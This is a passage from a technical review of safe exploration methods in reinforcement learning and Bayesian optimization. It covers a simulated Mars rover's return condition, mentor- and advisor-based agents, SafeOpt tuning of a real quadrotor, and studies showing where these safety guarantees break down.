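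Most research in this area is still not tested in real buildings. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of control methods from their abstracts. Eighteen had tested their method only in simulation, and five had used physical hardware or a working facility. It also found that the ranges of savings reported for different families of methods overlap almost completely, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Nor can BCOOLER's 9 and 13%, Zhan and colleagues' 14 to 21% and Google's 30%, because they have different baselines and measure different parts of the cooling system. The 2018 comparison on Google's server floor is still the best evidence from these systems on whether a controller learns more from random trials than from ordinary records, but it ran each model for only about one day.

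## A simulated Mars rover: exploring only where return is possible

A cooling controller that picks a poor setting wastes some power, but it can pick a better setting a few minutes later. If a rover drives down into a crater, the sides may be too steep to climb, and then it can't explore anywhere else. Limiting the size of each steering command doesn't prevent this, because the rover can still reach the bottom in small steps.

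In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) defined exploration as safe if the agent could return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability, given what it knows about the world. Within that limit, the agent may explore as it likes. They tested the rule in grid worlds and on a simulated rover crossing a map of real Martian terrain.

### Why the usual guarantees need a way back

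An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Most proofs that an exploration method works assume this, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose there are 200 actions that R-max has not yet tried enough. It tries each one ten times, and after each bad result the agent needs at most 50 steps to get back to where it was. Recovering from mistakes then takes at most 200 × 10 × 50 = 100,000 steps. That is 1% of a run of ten million steps, and a smaller share of a longer one. But an agent that gets stuck after a single mistake loses the rest of the run, however long that is.

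The other common assumption is that each attempt starts afresh, as in a video game. Marin Moreno, Brégère and Gaillard (2026) note in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* that such resets are often unrealistic. They prove a guarantee without resets, but for a group of identical agents. A rover alone on Mars has no such group, and nobody can lift it out of a crater. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that researchers tend to present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems.

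### The return condition

The agent starts with a belief, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be. It explores by an outbound policy until a recall comes at a random time T, and then it switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

E_belief [ E_outbound [ Pr(the return policy leads from S_T to s₀) ] ] ≥ δ.

Here s₀ is the starting state, S_T is the agent's state when it is recalled, and δ is the safety level the designers choose. The inner probability is the chance of getting home from S_T in one particular world. The formula averages this probability over the states the agent might be in when it is recalled, and then over all the worlds the agent considers possible.

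Suppose a rover spends half its time on a plain, from which it can always get home, and half in a crater. It estimates a 90% chance that the crater has a slope it can climb. Its chance of getting home is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the policy passes at δ = 0.95 and fails at δ = 0.98.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that the problem cannot be simplified to listing the safe states and forbidding the rest because, as with the cooling settings, whether a state is safe can depend on how often the agent visits it. If crossing a patch of sand strands the rover one time in ten, the rover has a 0.9 probability of surviving one crossing but only a 0.35 probability of surviving ten.

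The formula also requires a single return policy for all the worlds the agent considers possible, because it is not enough for each world to have some way back. Suppose the rover knows that one of two tracks leads home and the other ends in a pit, but not which is which. There is a way back in both worlds, yet the rover has only an even chance of taking it.

### Why the best single estimate misleads

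A tempting shortcut is to average the possible worlds into one model and plan with that. Suppose the rover is considering a drive into a hollow with one slope out, and there is an 80% chance that the slope is gentle enough to climb. If the slope is too steep, every attempt will fail, so trying repeatedly doesn't raise the rover's true chance of getting out above 80%.

In the averaged model, each attempt to climb succeeds with probability 0.8. A rover that fails can try again, so its chance of getting out is 0.96 within two attempts, 0.992 within three, and 1 with unlimited attempts. The planner wrongly rates the hollow as perfectly safe because the averaged model treats uncertainty about the slope as randomness that is redrawn independently on every attempt.

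The full condition avoids this error but is hard to check. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method handles every case in reasonable time as the problem grows. Their proof uses a route home that passes through a series of gates, each with three passages. Each passage is open or closed depending on one yes-or-no fact, and a fact that opens a passage at one gate may close a passage at another. A route has some chance of working only if it doesn't require the same fact to be both true and false. Finding such a route amounts to satisfying a logical formula with three alternatives in each clause, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

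### A stricter test that a computer can run

They replace the condition with a stricter one that is easier to check. The stricter condition uses the averaged model but subtracts a penalty for every move whose result is uncertain. If a move either always works or never does, and the agent believes it works with probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p).

For the slope out of the hollow, the penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt. In the averaged model the rover needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, so the penalties total 0.4 and lower its calculated chance of return from 1 to 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the test overestimates the risk as 40% instead of 20%. At δ = 0.7 it would forbid the drive, even though the true chance of return is above that threshold. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same doubling in a grid world where one of five possible heights of an unseen square would have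 blocked the way back. Their explorer made the move only when δ was 0.6 or lower.

The agent plans in two stages. It first finds the best way home from every state and a lower bound on the chance that it works. It then finds the outbound policy expected to explore the most among those whose average chance of return is at least δ. Linear programming solves both problems efficiently. After each move, the agent updates its belief with what it sees and plans again. The method works with any exploration rule that gives a bonus for unfamiliar states, including R-max.

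Before each new plan, the published algorithm also resets "home" to wherever the agent is. With δ = 1 this does no harm, because the agent can retrace its route one stage at a time. With a lower δ, each plan may take a new risk, and the algorithm doesn't track the total. Setting δ to 0.98 therefore limits the risk of each plan to 2%, but the rover's chance of getting stuck at some point in a long expedition may be well above that.

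### Grid worlds and a crater on Mars

In the grid worlds, every square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. Moldovan and Abbeel tested a version of R-max, which favours moves that reveal many unknown squares, with and without the return condition. In their examples, the agent without the condition jumped into low areas and got stuck, while the agent with it uncovered the whole map.

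They then generated random grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, with 20 to 60% of the squares walled off. The safe explorer uncovered a larger share of these grids too. A safety constraint usually reduces performance to some extent, but here it improved exploration because an agent that gets trapped can't explore any further.

The Martian test used height data from a satellite camera for an area of 2 by 1 kilometres, divided into squares 20 metres wide. The simulated rover was modelled on the Mars Science Laboratory. It could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees without slipping, so many descents were one-way. Instructions from Earth took 16.6 minutes to arrive, in which time a rover at top speed would cover about 20 metres, so it had to judge the slopes for itself. Each simulation lasted 15,000 steps. The score was how much the rover reduced the entropy, or uncertainty,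 of its height map.

| Safety level δ | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No safety condition | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover without a safety condition soon got stuck in a crater. Even at the cautious level of δ = 0.98, the safe explorer learned more than twice as much as this rover, and at δ = 0.70 eleven times as much. The rover could not explore at δ = 1, because the satellite data always left some doubt about the way back. When Moldovan and Abbeel applied δ = 0.98 to the averaged model without the penalty, the rover did as badly as with no safety condition.

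These results come from one stretch of simulated terrain, and the rover started with a rough map of all of it. It was also given the exact condition that could trap it, a slope of more than 5 degrees. The return condition uses such information to make the rover cautious, but the information has to come from elsewhere.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with two identical doors. One leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other to a shaft where the agent earns 0 forever. The shaft is behind the left door in world X and the right door in world Y. Everything the agent has seen so far is equally likely in both worlds.

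Let q be the probability that the agent opens the left door. Over T steps, its expected loss is q × T in world X and (1 − q) × T in world Y. The two losses add up to T, so in at least one world the agent loses T/2 or more, whatever q is. Better statistics can't help, because the agent has no evidence until it opens a door, and by then it is too late to change its choice.

If the corridor gives a reward of 0.4 per step, the agent can survive by staying there, but it loses 0.6 × T in both worlds compared with an agent that knows the right door. It can stay safe or risk a door for a higher reward, but no rule guarantees a loss that grows more slowly than T in both worlds. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same argument with a pair of mirrored environments. She adds that algorithms designed for low regret across sufficiently general classes of environments eventually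 enter every trap they encounter.

### Curiosity and the cat

Low regret may be too much to ask of an agent in such a world. A weaker standard, asymptotic optimality, only requires the agent to do as well in the long run as any agent could from its current position. An agent at the bottom of the shaft meets this standard, since no agent could do better from there.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this weaker standard is dangerous. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including environments that change over time or depend on everything that has happened so far. The theorem assumes that nobody resets the agent and that its actual environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly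 maximal reward forever.

Under these assumptions, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible, because a capable agent in the real world could normally find a way to destroy itself. Applied to the agent's destruction, the result means that the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

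The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything forever. Suppose it carries out some plan, such as jumping off a roof, nine times and never again. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the tenth jump and give maximal rewards from then on. The agent never sees a difference between the two, so it behaves the same way in both. It never makes the jump that would bring maximal rewards in the second environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must therefore jump a tenth time, and the same argument applies to every later jump.

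If each jump is fatal with probability at least 1%, the agent survives 500 jumps with probability at most 0.99^500, which is about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. As a child, one of the three researchers had wondered whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. It bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing a great deal.

This proof covers what they call strong asymptotic optimality. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only approach optimal performance on average over time.

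### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't apply to every learning agent. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments and maximises its expected reward, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with an even chance that it never changes. With a discount factor of 0.9 (each step counts for 90% as much as the one before), trying the uncertain action at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, which makes it the better choice. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the certain 0.5, so it is reasonable for the agent to give up, even though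 it may miss out on reward.

The theorem also puts no time limit on destruction, which might come after a thousand steps or after longer than the universe will last. And "incapacitated" covers some harmless outcomes. If engineers block access to every hazard, the agent can no longer be destroyed, so it counts as incapacitated and the theorem holds without anyone coming to harm. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself.

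The theorem's most important condition is that the agent rules nothing out, even the idea that the tenth jump leads to paradise. The conclusion does not apply if the designer excludes such possibilities or accepts an agent that sometimes misses them. The theorem is therefore more an argument against a popular standard of success than a prediction about actual machines.

### Learning from a mentor

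In the two-door example, one question to someone who knows the building would solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues built this idea into an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough from watching a mentor, it lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise, it takes the action it currently believes is best. They proved that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it handing over control falls to zero.

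The test of Mentee used a 10 by 10 grid in which some squares dispensed rewards and others were traps that deducted 30 points on every later step. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The mentor chose about 7% of Mentee's moves. However, Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and it can still destroy itself when it isn't exploring if it wrongly predicts that an action is harmless.

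Cohen and Hutter (2020) address this weakness in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent keeps enough of its most probable models of the world to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and judges every plan by the worst result any of these models predicts. If designers make the agent pessimistic enough, then with high probability either the mentor is the first to cause an event of a given kind or no such event ever happens. The designers don't need to specify the event precisely. Nobody could run the agent as defined, however, because the calculation is intractable.

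A mentor who demonstrates also has an advantage over a supervisor who vetoes bad actions, as supervisors did in experiments with Atari games. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may fail to recognise some dangerous sequences of actions because they are too complicated, but would be unlikely to carry one out by accident.

### Kosoy's advisor

Kosoy showed how much such help can achieve when the list of possible worlds is finite. Her agent has one extra action, which is to delegate. An advisor then acts in its place, and the agent sees the advisor's action and its result. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and that in every state it has at least some small probability of taking the action that is best in the long run.

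The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling, regularly drawing one of its hypotheses and following the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks the action against every hypothesis it has not yet discarded. If at least one of them implies that the advisor would never take the action, the action might be a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor.

In the corridor, suppose the agent picks hypothesis X, under which the right door is the good one. It hasn't ruled out hypothesis Y, under which the right door is fatal, so it delegates to the advisor. The advisor opens the right door. A sane advisor would never do that if Y were true, so the agent rules out Y and no longer needs to ask.

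Kosoy measures performance against a horizon, roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still matter. Total regret grows at most as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows roughly as the horizon to the power 1/4. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret grows a thousandfold and the number of delegations about tenfold. The agent can also end up far better than its advisor, who might take the best action only 1% of the time, whereas an agent that always delegated would never improve on the advisor.

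The guarantee depends on the list of hypotheses including the true description of both the world and the advisor's behavior. The bounds also get worse as the list grows, roughly in proportion to its length to the power 1.5. The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, so there is a small chance that it discards the true one and enters a trap.

### How many questions it takes

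A real agent almost never meets the same situation twice, so it has to judge whether advice about one situation applies to another. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that sees a new situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of surviving is the product of these probabilities. With a probability of 0.999 per step, it survives 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. The agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor therefore has to shrink towards zero, because even a low average risk adds up over many steps.

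They assume "local generalization", meaning that if the agent uses the mentor's action from one situation in another, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant. They prove that even with this assumption, an agent in general must either keep asking the mentor at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case.

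The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so advice about one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L = 1, and the agent asks the mentor about 100 sections and has to guess in the rest. A wrong guess adds an average risk of 0.000025, but in a million steps the agent makes nearly 500,000 wrong guesses. Its chance of surviving is about four in a million, while the mentor would certainly survive.

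The outlook improves if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when there is no danger. The agent weighs the policies in this class by how well they match the mentor's answers, and follows one when the situation resembles one it has already asked about. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The agent makes few mistakes because the class is learnable, and each mistake adds little risk because the agent acts alone only in familiar situations. For example, if it makes 50 mistakes and each adds at most 0.01% to the risk, the total added risk is at most 0.5%.

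When a single number can describe each situation, the extra risk over T steps shrinks roughly as T to the power −1/3, and the number of questions grows as T to the power 5/6. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million steps would require about 100,000 questions and carry an extra risk of about 1%.

This agent only tries to stay alive, which it could often do by standing still. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in worlds with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. The paper compares the agent with a mentor that starts from the same state and then chooses its own actions. If the agent falls down the shaft while the mentor takes the good door, the agent's regret grows with every later step. Under some older definitions of regret, the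 agent would count as doing well, because those compare it only with what was still possible from the bottom of the shaft.

Both the regret and the number of questions grow at most as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), again leaving out constants and logarithms, where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The share of steps on which the agent asks falls to zero, but very slowly if n is large. Over a million steps, the formula gives about 32,000 questions for n = 1, 534,000 for n = 10 and 934,000 for n = 100. It gives questions on 1% of steps only for a run of a hundred million steps with n = 1, or 10^44 steps with n = 10.

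Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Their agent starts with no experience, and they suggest that giving it some initial data could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks the mentor. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and building one is a major open problem. Unlike Kosoy's agent, theirs learns only from the mentor's answers and has no guarantee of doing better than the mentor.

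All these results depend on a mentor who is safe and available in time. The rover's operators on Earth might be safe mentors, but with a delay of 16.6 minutes, the rover would have to stop and wait for every answer. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no almost-always-safe mentor exists for a high-stakes application, it may be better not to attempt it.

### Almost nothing is strictly reversible

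One objection to the return condition is that it forbids too much. A rover that drives a metre and comes back has used energy, worn its wheels and left tracks. If the state included these changes, the rover could never return to its starting state and would have to stay where it was. Many useful actions are also meant to be permanent, such as drilling a rock sample or delivering a parcel.

Moldovan and Abbeel avoid the extreme version of this problem by limiting what the state includes. Their rover counts as having returned when it is back on the same square, whatever the condition of its wheels. The designers therefore decide which changes matter, and they can include too many or too few. If the state doesn't record a valuable instrument, a rover that crushes it and then drives home still counts as having returned.

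In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Moldovan and Abbeel explain that the condition allows actions that can't be reversed immediately, as long as they can be reversed eventually. The agent may drop down a cliff that it can't climb if it knows a longer way back. A move that looks unsafe at first can become permissible once the agent has seen more of the map, as happened in one of their grids. But they assume that the agent can reach its goal and still return to the start, so the method doesn't suit a rover whose best destination lies at the bottom of a one-way slope.

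The two doors show the drawback of requiring reversibility most clearly. Neither door allows a return, so the agent stays in the corridor forever, even after someone has told it which door is good. Kosoy's standard handles this case better because it rules out traps rather than all irreversible actions. Opening the good door is irreversible but isn't a trap, so the agent may open it once it has enough evidence.

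However, recognising a trap takes more knowledge than checking whether the agent can return. A rover can tell from a map of slopes whether it could drive back, without knowing what is worth finding on Mars. To tell whether a move would lower its long-run prospects, it has to know what lies on both sides of the move, which is usually what it is exploring to find out. Kosoy's agent gets this knowledge from its advisor. An agent without an advisor can still check whether a move is reversible, though this is a crude substitute for checking whether the move preserves its prospects.

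A compromise is to penalize irreversible actions instead of banning them. In *Learning to Undo* (2025), the agent estimates each action's reversibility on a scale from 0 to 1, and its reward is reduced by λ × (1 − reversibility). With λ = 0.5, an action with a reward of 1 and a reversibility of 0.2 has a penalized reward of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The agent will still take it if the alternatives are worth less. A penalty can't rule out disaster, because a large enough expected reward will outweigh it, and the agent has to estimate reversibility from experience that may not include the fatal case.

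Designers can also replace reversibility with another standard that fits the task. For a chemical plant that has to stay in production, Moldovan and Abbeel suggest requiring that expected revenue cover expenses while the controller experiments. For a robot helicopter, they suggest asking experienced pilots for the ranges of tilt, position and speed from which it would land safely if its controls shut down.

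## A quadrotor: growing a region known to be safe

Moldovan and Abbeel gave their simulated rover the exact slope that would trap it. Engineers tuning a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, don't have an equivalent limit to give its controller. The controller uses gains, which set how strongly it corrects errors in position or speed. Some gains make the aircraft quick and steady and others make it crash, and without an accurate model nobody can tell beforehand where the safe range ends.

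In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) proposed SafeOpt for problems of this kind. It starts from at least one setting known to be safe. It tries only settings in the safe set, which are those it can certify as safe from the evidence so far, and gradually extends that set. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used a modified version to tune a real quadrotor in 30 test flights, none of which used an unsafe setting.

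SafeOpt classifies a setting as safe if its performance is at least a threshold h. On the quadrotor, low performance is a proxy for danger, because an unstable controller scores badly if the test lasts long enough.

### A forecast and its margin of error

SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process to predict how well an untried setting will perform and how uncertain that prediction is. The Gaussian process treats the performances of all the settings as random quantities with a joint bell-curve distribution. A function called the kernel determines how strongly the performances of any two settings are correlated, usually based on the distance between them. A measurement at one setting therefore changes the predictions for nearby settings a lot and those for distant settings very little.

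With the kernel from the quadrotor flights, the correlation is 0.95 for gains 0.01 apart, 0.48 for gains 0.05 apart and 0.14 for gains 0.1 apart. Suppose the initial forecast for every setting is 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the first flight measures a performance of 2 without noise. For a gain 0.01 away, the forecast rises to 1.90 and its standard deviation falls to 0.31. At 0.05, the forecast is 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.88. At 0.1, it is 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.99, so the flight has barely reduced the uncertainty there.

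SafeOpt calculates a lower bound by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the forecast, and an upper bound by adding the same amount. With a multiplier of 2, the lower bound is about 1.3 at a distance of 0.01 and −0.8 at 0.05.

### The certification rule

SafeOpt also assumes a limit L on how much performance can change per unit of distance between settings. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. If x is already in the safe set, SafeOpt certifies another setting x′ when

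lower bound at x − L × distance from x to x′ ≥ h.

Suppose the lower bound at x is 1, the threshold is 0 and L is 2. At a distance of 0.5, the worst possible performance is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, which is just acceptable. At 0.6 it is −0.2, so the rule certifies exactly the points within 0.5 of x.

SafeOpt can now try a setting at the edge of this region. If performance falls as steeply as L allows, it will be 0 there and the region can't grow further in that direction. But if it falls more gently and the lower bound at the edge is, say, 0.8, the rule certifies another 0.4, which extends the safe set to 0.9 from the starting point.

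### Widening the region or improving the setting

SafeOpt chooses its next trial from two kinds of setting. An "expander" is a safe setting where a good result could certify new settings as safe. A possible best setting is one whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound found so far. SafeOpt tries whichever of these settings has the widest gap between its bounds.

Suppose the highest lower bound so far is 1.2, and L and h are as before. Setting A, near the edge of the safe set, has bounds of 0.3 and 1.1. It can't be the best setting, but a good result could raise the distance it certifies from 0.15 to 0.55. Setting B has bounds of 1.2 and 1.7, so it may well be the best. SafeOpt tries A first because the gap between its bounds is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for B.

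Sui and colleagues compared this rule with a simpler one that always tries the safe setting with the highest upper bound. On 100 randomly generated functions, each with 100 starting points, SafeOpt found better settings on average. The simpler method sometimes didn't try mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set, so it never reached the better ones beyond them.

They also tested SafeOpt on recorded data from film ratings and from electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats. SafeOpt rarely chose anything below the threshold, but an ordinary optimistic method soon chose options below it. For one film viewer, its fourth recommendation was below the threshold.

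### Safe settings it can never reach

Sui and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, SafeOpt very probably never tries an unsafe setting and gets close to the best reachable one in a finite number of trials. However, the best reachable setting may be much worse than the best safe setting.

Suppose there is a single gain to tune, and it is safe from 0 to 1, unsafe from 1 to 2, and safe again from 2 to 3. The search starts at 0.5. If L is correct, SafeOpt never certifies an unsafe setting, so the range it certifies around any point below 1 must end before the unsafe stretch and can't include settings beyond it. SafeOpt will therefore never try a gain of 2.5, even if that is the best one.

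With two gains, the safe set may grow around an unsafe patch if a corridor of safe settings connects the two sides. The corridor has to be safe by some margin, because SafeOpt can certify almost nothing around a setting that only just meets the threshold. If the engineers already know a safe setting in each region, SafeOpt can explore both.

### Thirty flights

Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. Its built-in controller was proprietary, so they had no accurate model of how the aircraft would respond. They tuned two gains, one for errors in position and one for speed. In each test the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the program scored its movement and control effort over five seconds, using measurements from overhead cameras.

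The program could choose from 10,000 combinations of two gains, each between −0.6 and 0.1. The group deliberately included positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. The starting gains, both −0.4, were stable but performed poorly, and lowering them further made the drone unstable. The group set the safety threshold slightly below the starting performance, because the program could not have certified any neighbouring settings as safe if the two had been equal.

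The first three flights used gains close to the starting ones. The program then took larger steps to extend the safe set, and finally concentrated on the most promising area. The best gains it found made the drone move quickly and smoothly. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, an ordinary optimiser would have started by setting both gains to 0.1, because the forecast was most uncertain there, and the drone would have been unstable.

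Their version of SafeOpt certified any setting whose own lower bound was above the threshold, without using L. In the earlier example, where the first flight measured a performance of 2, this certifies gains up to about 0.03 away. The group saw L as one more number to tune, but their version still depends on an assumption about smoothness, because the kernel has a length scale that sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. They set this length scale to 0.05 for both gains before the flights.

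A longer study, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), separated safety from performance. A controller can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot dangerously, so the newer version predicts each safety measure separately and requires all of them to pass. When the researchers tuned a more complex flight controller, the program tried only safe settings with the safety constraints but eventually tried an unsafe one without them. A laptop chose each setting in less than a second.

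The flights show that the method can work on real hardware, but 30 successes are weak evidence about rare failures. The program used a multiplier of 2 throughout, which roughly limits the risk of each flight rather than the total risk. If the errors follow a bell curve, a setting exactly at the edge of the safe set has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent trials at the edge would give about an even chance of at least one unsafe flight. Most of the actual trials were probably safer, because many were well inside the edge.

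### From settings to places

The drone could switch to any certified gains for its next flight, but a rover has to drive to each new place. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adapted SafeOpt to this problem. Their method, SafeMDP, adds a state to the places the agent may visit only if it meets three conditions:

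1. The certification rule shows that the state is safe.
2. The agent can reach it in one move from a state it may already visit.
3. The agent can get back to the earlier states through certified ones.

The agent then takes the shortest certified route to the most uncertain state that might extend the safe set. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeMDP explores everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy, without entering an unsafe state. They assumed that the agent knows exactly where each move leads and only has to learn which moves are safe.

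They tested it on a map of Martian terrain measuring 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the program used a limit of 25 degrees as a safety margin. A one-metre step could therefore rise by at most 47 centimetres instead of 58. The rover started on a plain between a hill too steep to climb and a crater it couldn't get out of.

In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that did not check for a way back soon got stuck. A version that checked for a way back but not for steep slopes drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move, because its map of possible moves was drawn as if Mars were flat. A third version kept all the conditions but visited the most uncertain safe places, and it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

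However, Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the kernel to get both safety and good exploration on this terrain. They could do this because the rover was simulated. A real rover couldn't safely test several kernels, since a bad one could let it drive into the crater.

### What the guarantee rests on

The guarantee requires a safe start, a correct limit on the measurement noise and a correct description of how smooth the performance function is. The safe start is often the easiest of these to provide, since engineers usually have a cautious controller that works, even if it performs poorly.

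Noise can make a setting look safer than it is. Suppose the measured performance is 1, the error is at most 0.2 and L is 2. The true performance is then at least 0.8, which certifies every setting within 0.4 as safe. But if the error can actually reach 0.5, the true performance may be only 0.5, and a setting 0.4 away could have a performance of 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.3.

A wrong L causes similar problems. In the first example, the rule certified everything within 0.5 of a setting with a lower bound of 1. If performance can change by 4 per unit instead of 2, a setting at that distance could perform as low as 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1, and only settings within 0.25 were certain to be safe. If L is too high, SafeOpt is safe but overcautious. With L = 10, it could certify only settings within 0.1, and if the grid of settings is coarser than that, it can't certify any new ones.

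The original proof also needs a limit on the norm of the performance function. Roughly, the norm measures how large and wiggly the function is relative to the chosen kernel. SafeOpt uses this limit to decide how many standard deviations to subtract.

The original formula is so cautious that it is almost useless in practice. Even with its measure of the kernel's complexity set to only 1 and a 5% chance of failure, it requires a margin of more than 200 standard deviations after ten trials, whereas Berkenkamp and colleagues used a margin of 2.

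### When the numbers are wrong

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, usually a fixed multiplier such as 2, 3 or 4, so the proof's guarantee no longer applies. To test whether this replacement also causes unsafe trials, they generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function.

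| How the method judged safety | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier of 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Norm assumed to be 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Norm assumed to be 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Norm assumed to be 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
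| L and a noise limit only | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

Final performance is scaled so that the threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%. The second to fourth rows use a newer formula, much less cautious than the original. Even so, almost a third of the runs with the correct norm never got started. With a fixed multiplier of 2, the average was only 4%, so most functions must have caused little trouble. But on one function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs included an unsafe trial, and an engineer with a single aircraft doesn't know which kind of function that aircraft has.

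Guessing a high norm to be safe isn't a good solution, because using twice the correct value stopped two thirds of the runs. Engineers also have no reliable way to work out the norm from what they know about a machine. A later summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure that a method that relies on the norm is safe in practice.

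The last row of the table shows their alternative, LoSBO. It certifies a setting when

measured performance − noise limit − L × distance ≥ h.

LoSBO now uses the Gaussian process only to choose which certified setting to try next. Wrong forecasts may slow the search, but they won't make it unsafe. The safety guarantee is also absolute rather than highly probable, provided that L and the noise limit are correct. However, there is no proof that LoSBO will explore everything it can reach.

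LoSBO still needs L. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the function itself and added 10%, which is impossible when the function is unknown. They argue that engineers can estimate L more easily than the norm, because L is the function's steepest slope, and may be able to get it from physics or a detailed simulator. Estimating L from trials is circular, because LoSBO needs L to keep those trials safe.

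Other researchers try to estimate the norm during the search. *PACSBO* (2024) does this from the data collected so far. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting search is safe with high probability. It also points out that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm, so the choice between the two approaches depends on what the engineers already know.

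### Cheaper forecasts

For 30 flights, the computing time is negligible. But the time needed for a standard Gaussian process update grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long. This is a problem for a rover that measures the ground at every step with only a small onboard computer.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a local average. The forecast for each square on a map is the average of the measurements taken within a fixed radius of it. The program stores running totals for every square, and a new measurement changes only the totals nearby, so each update takes the same time however many measurements came before.

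The margin of error has two parts. One comes from noise and shrinks as measurements accumulate. The other is L times the radius, because the true values may differ across the area being averaged. In the tests, L was 0.08 per square and the radius was one square, so the second part stayed at 0.08 however much data the program collected. The method also extends the safe set more cautiously and needs more trials.

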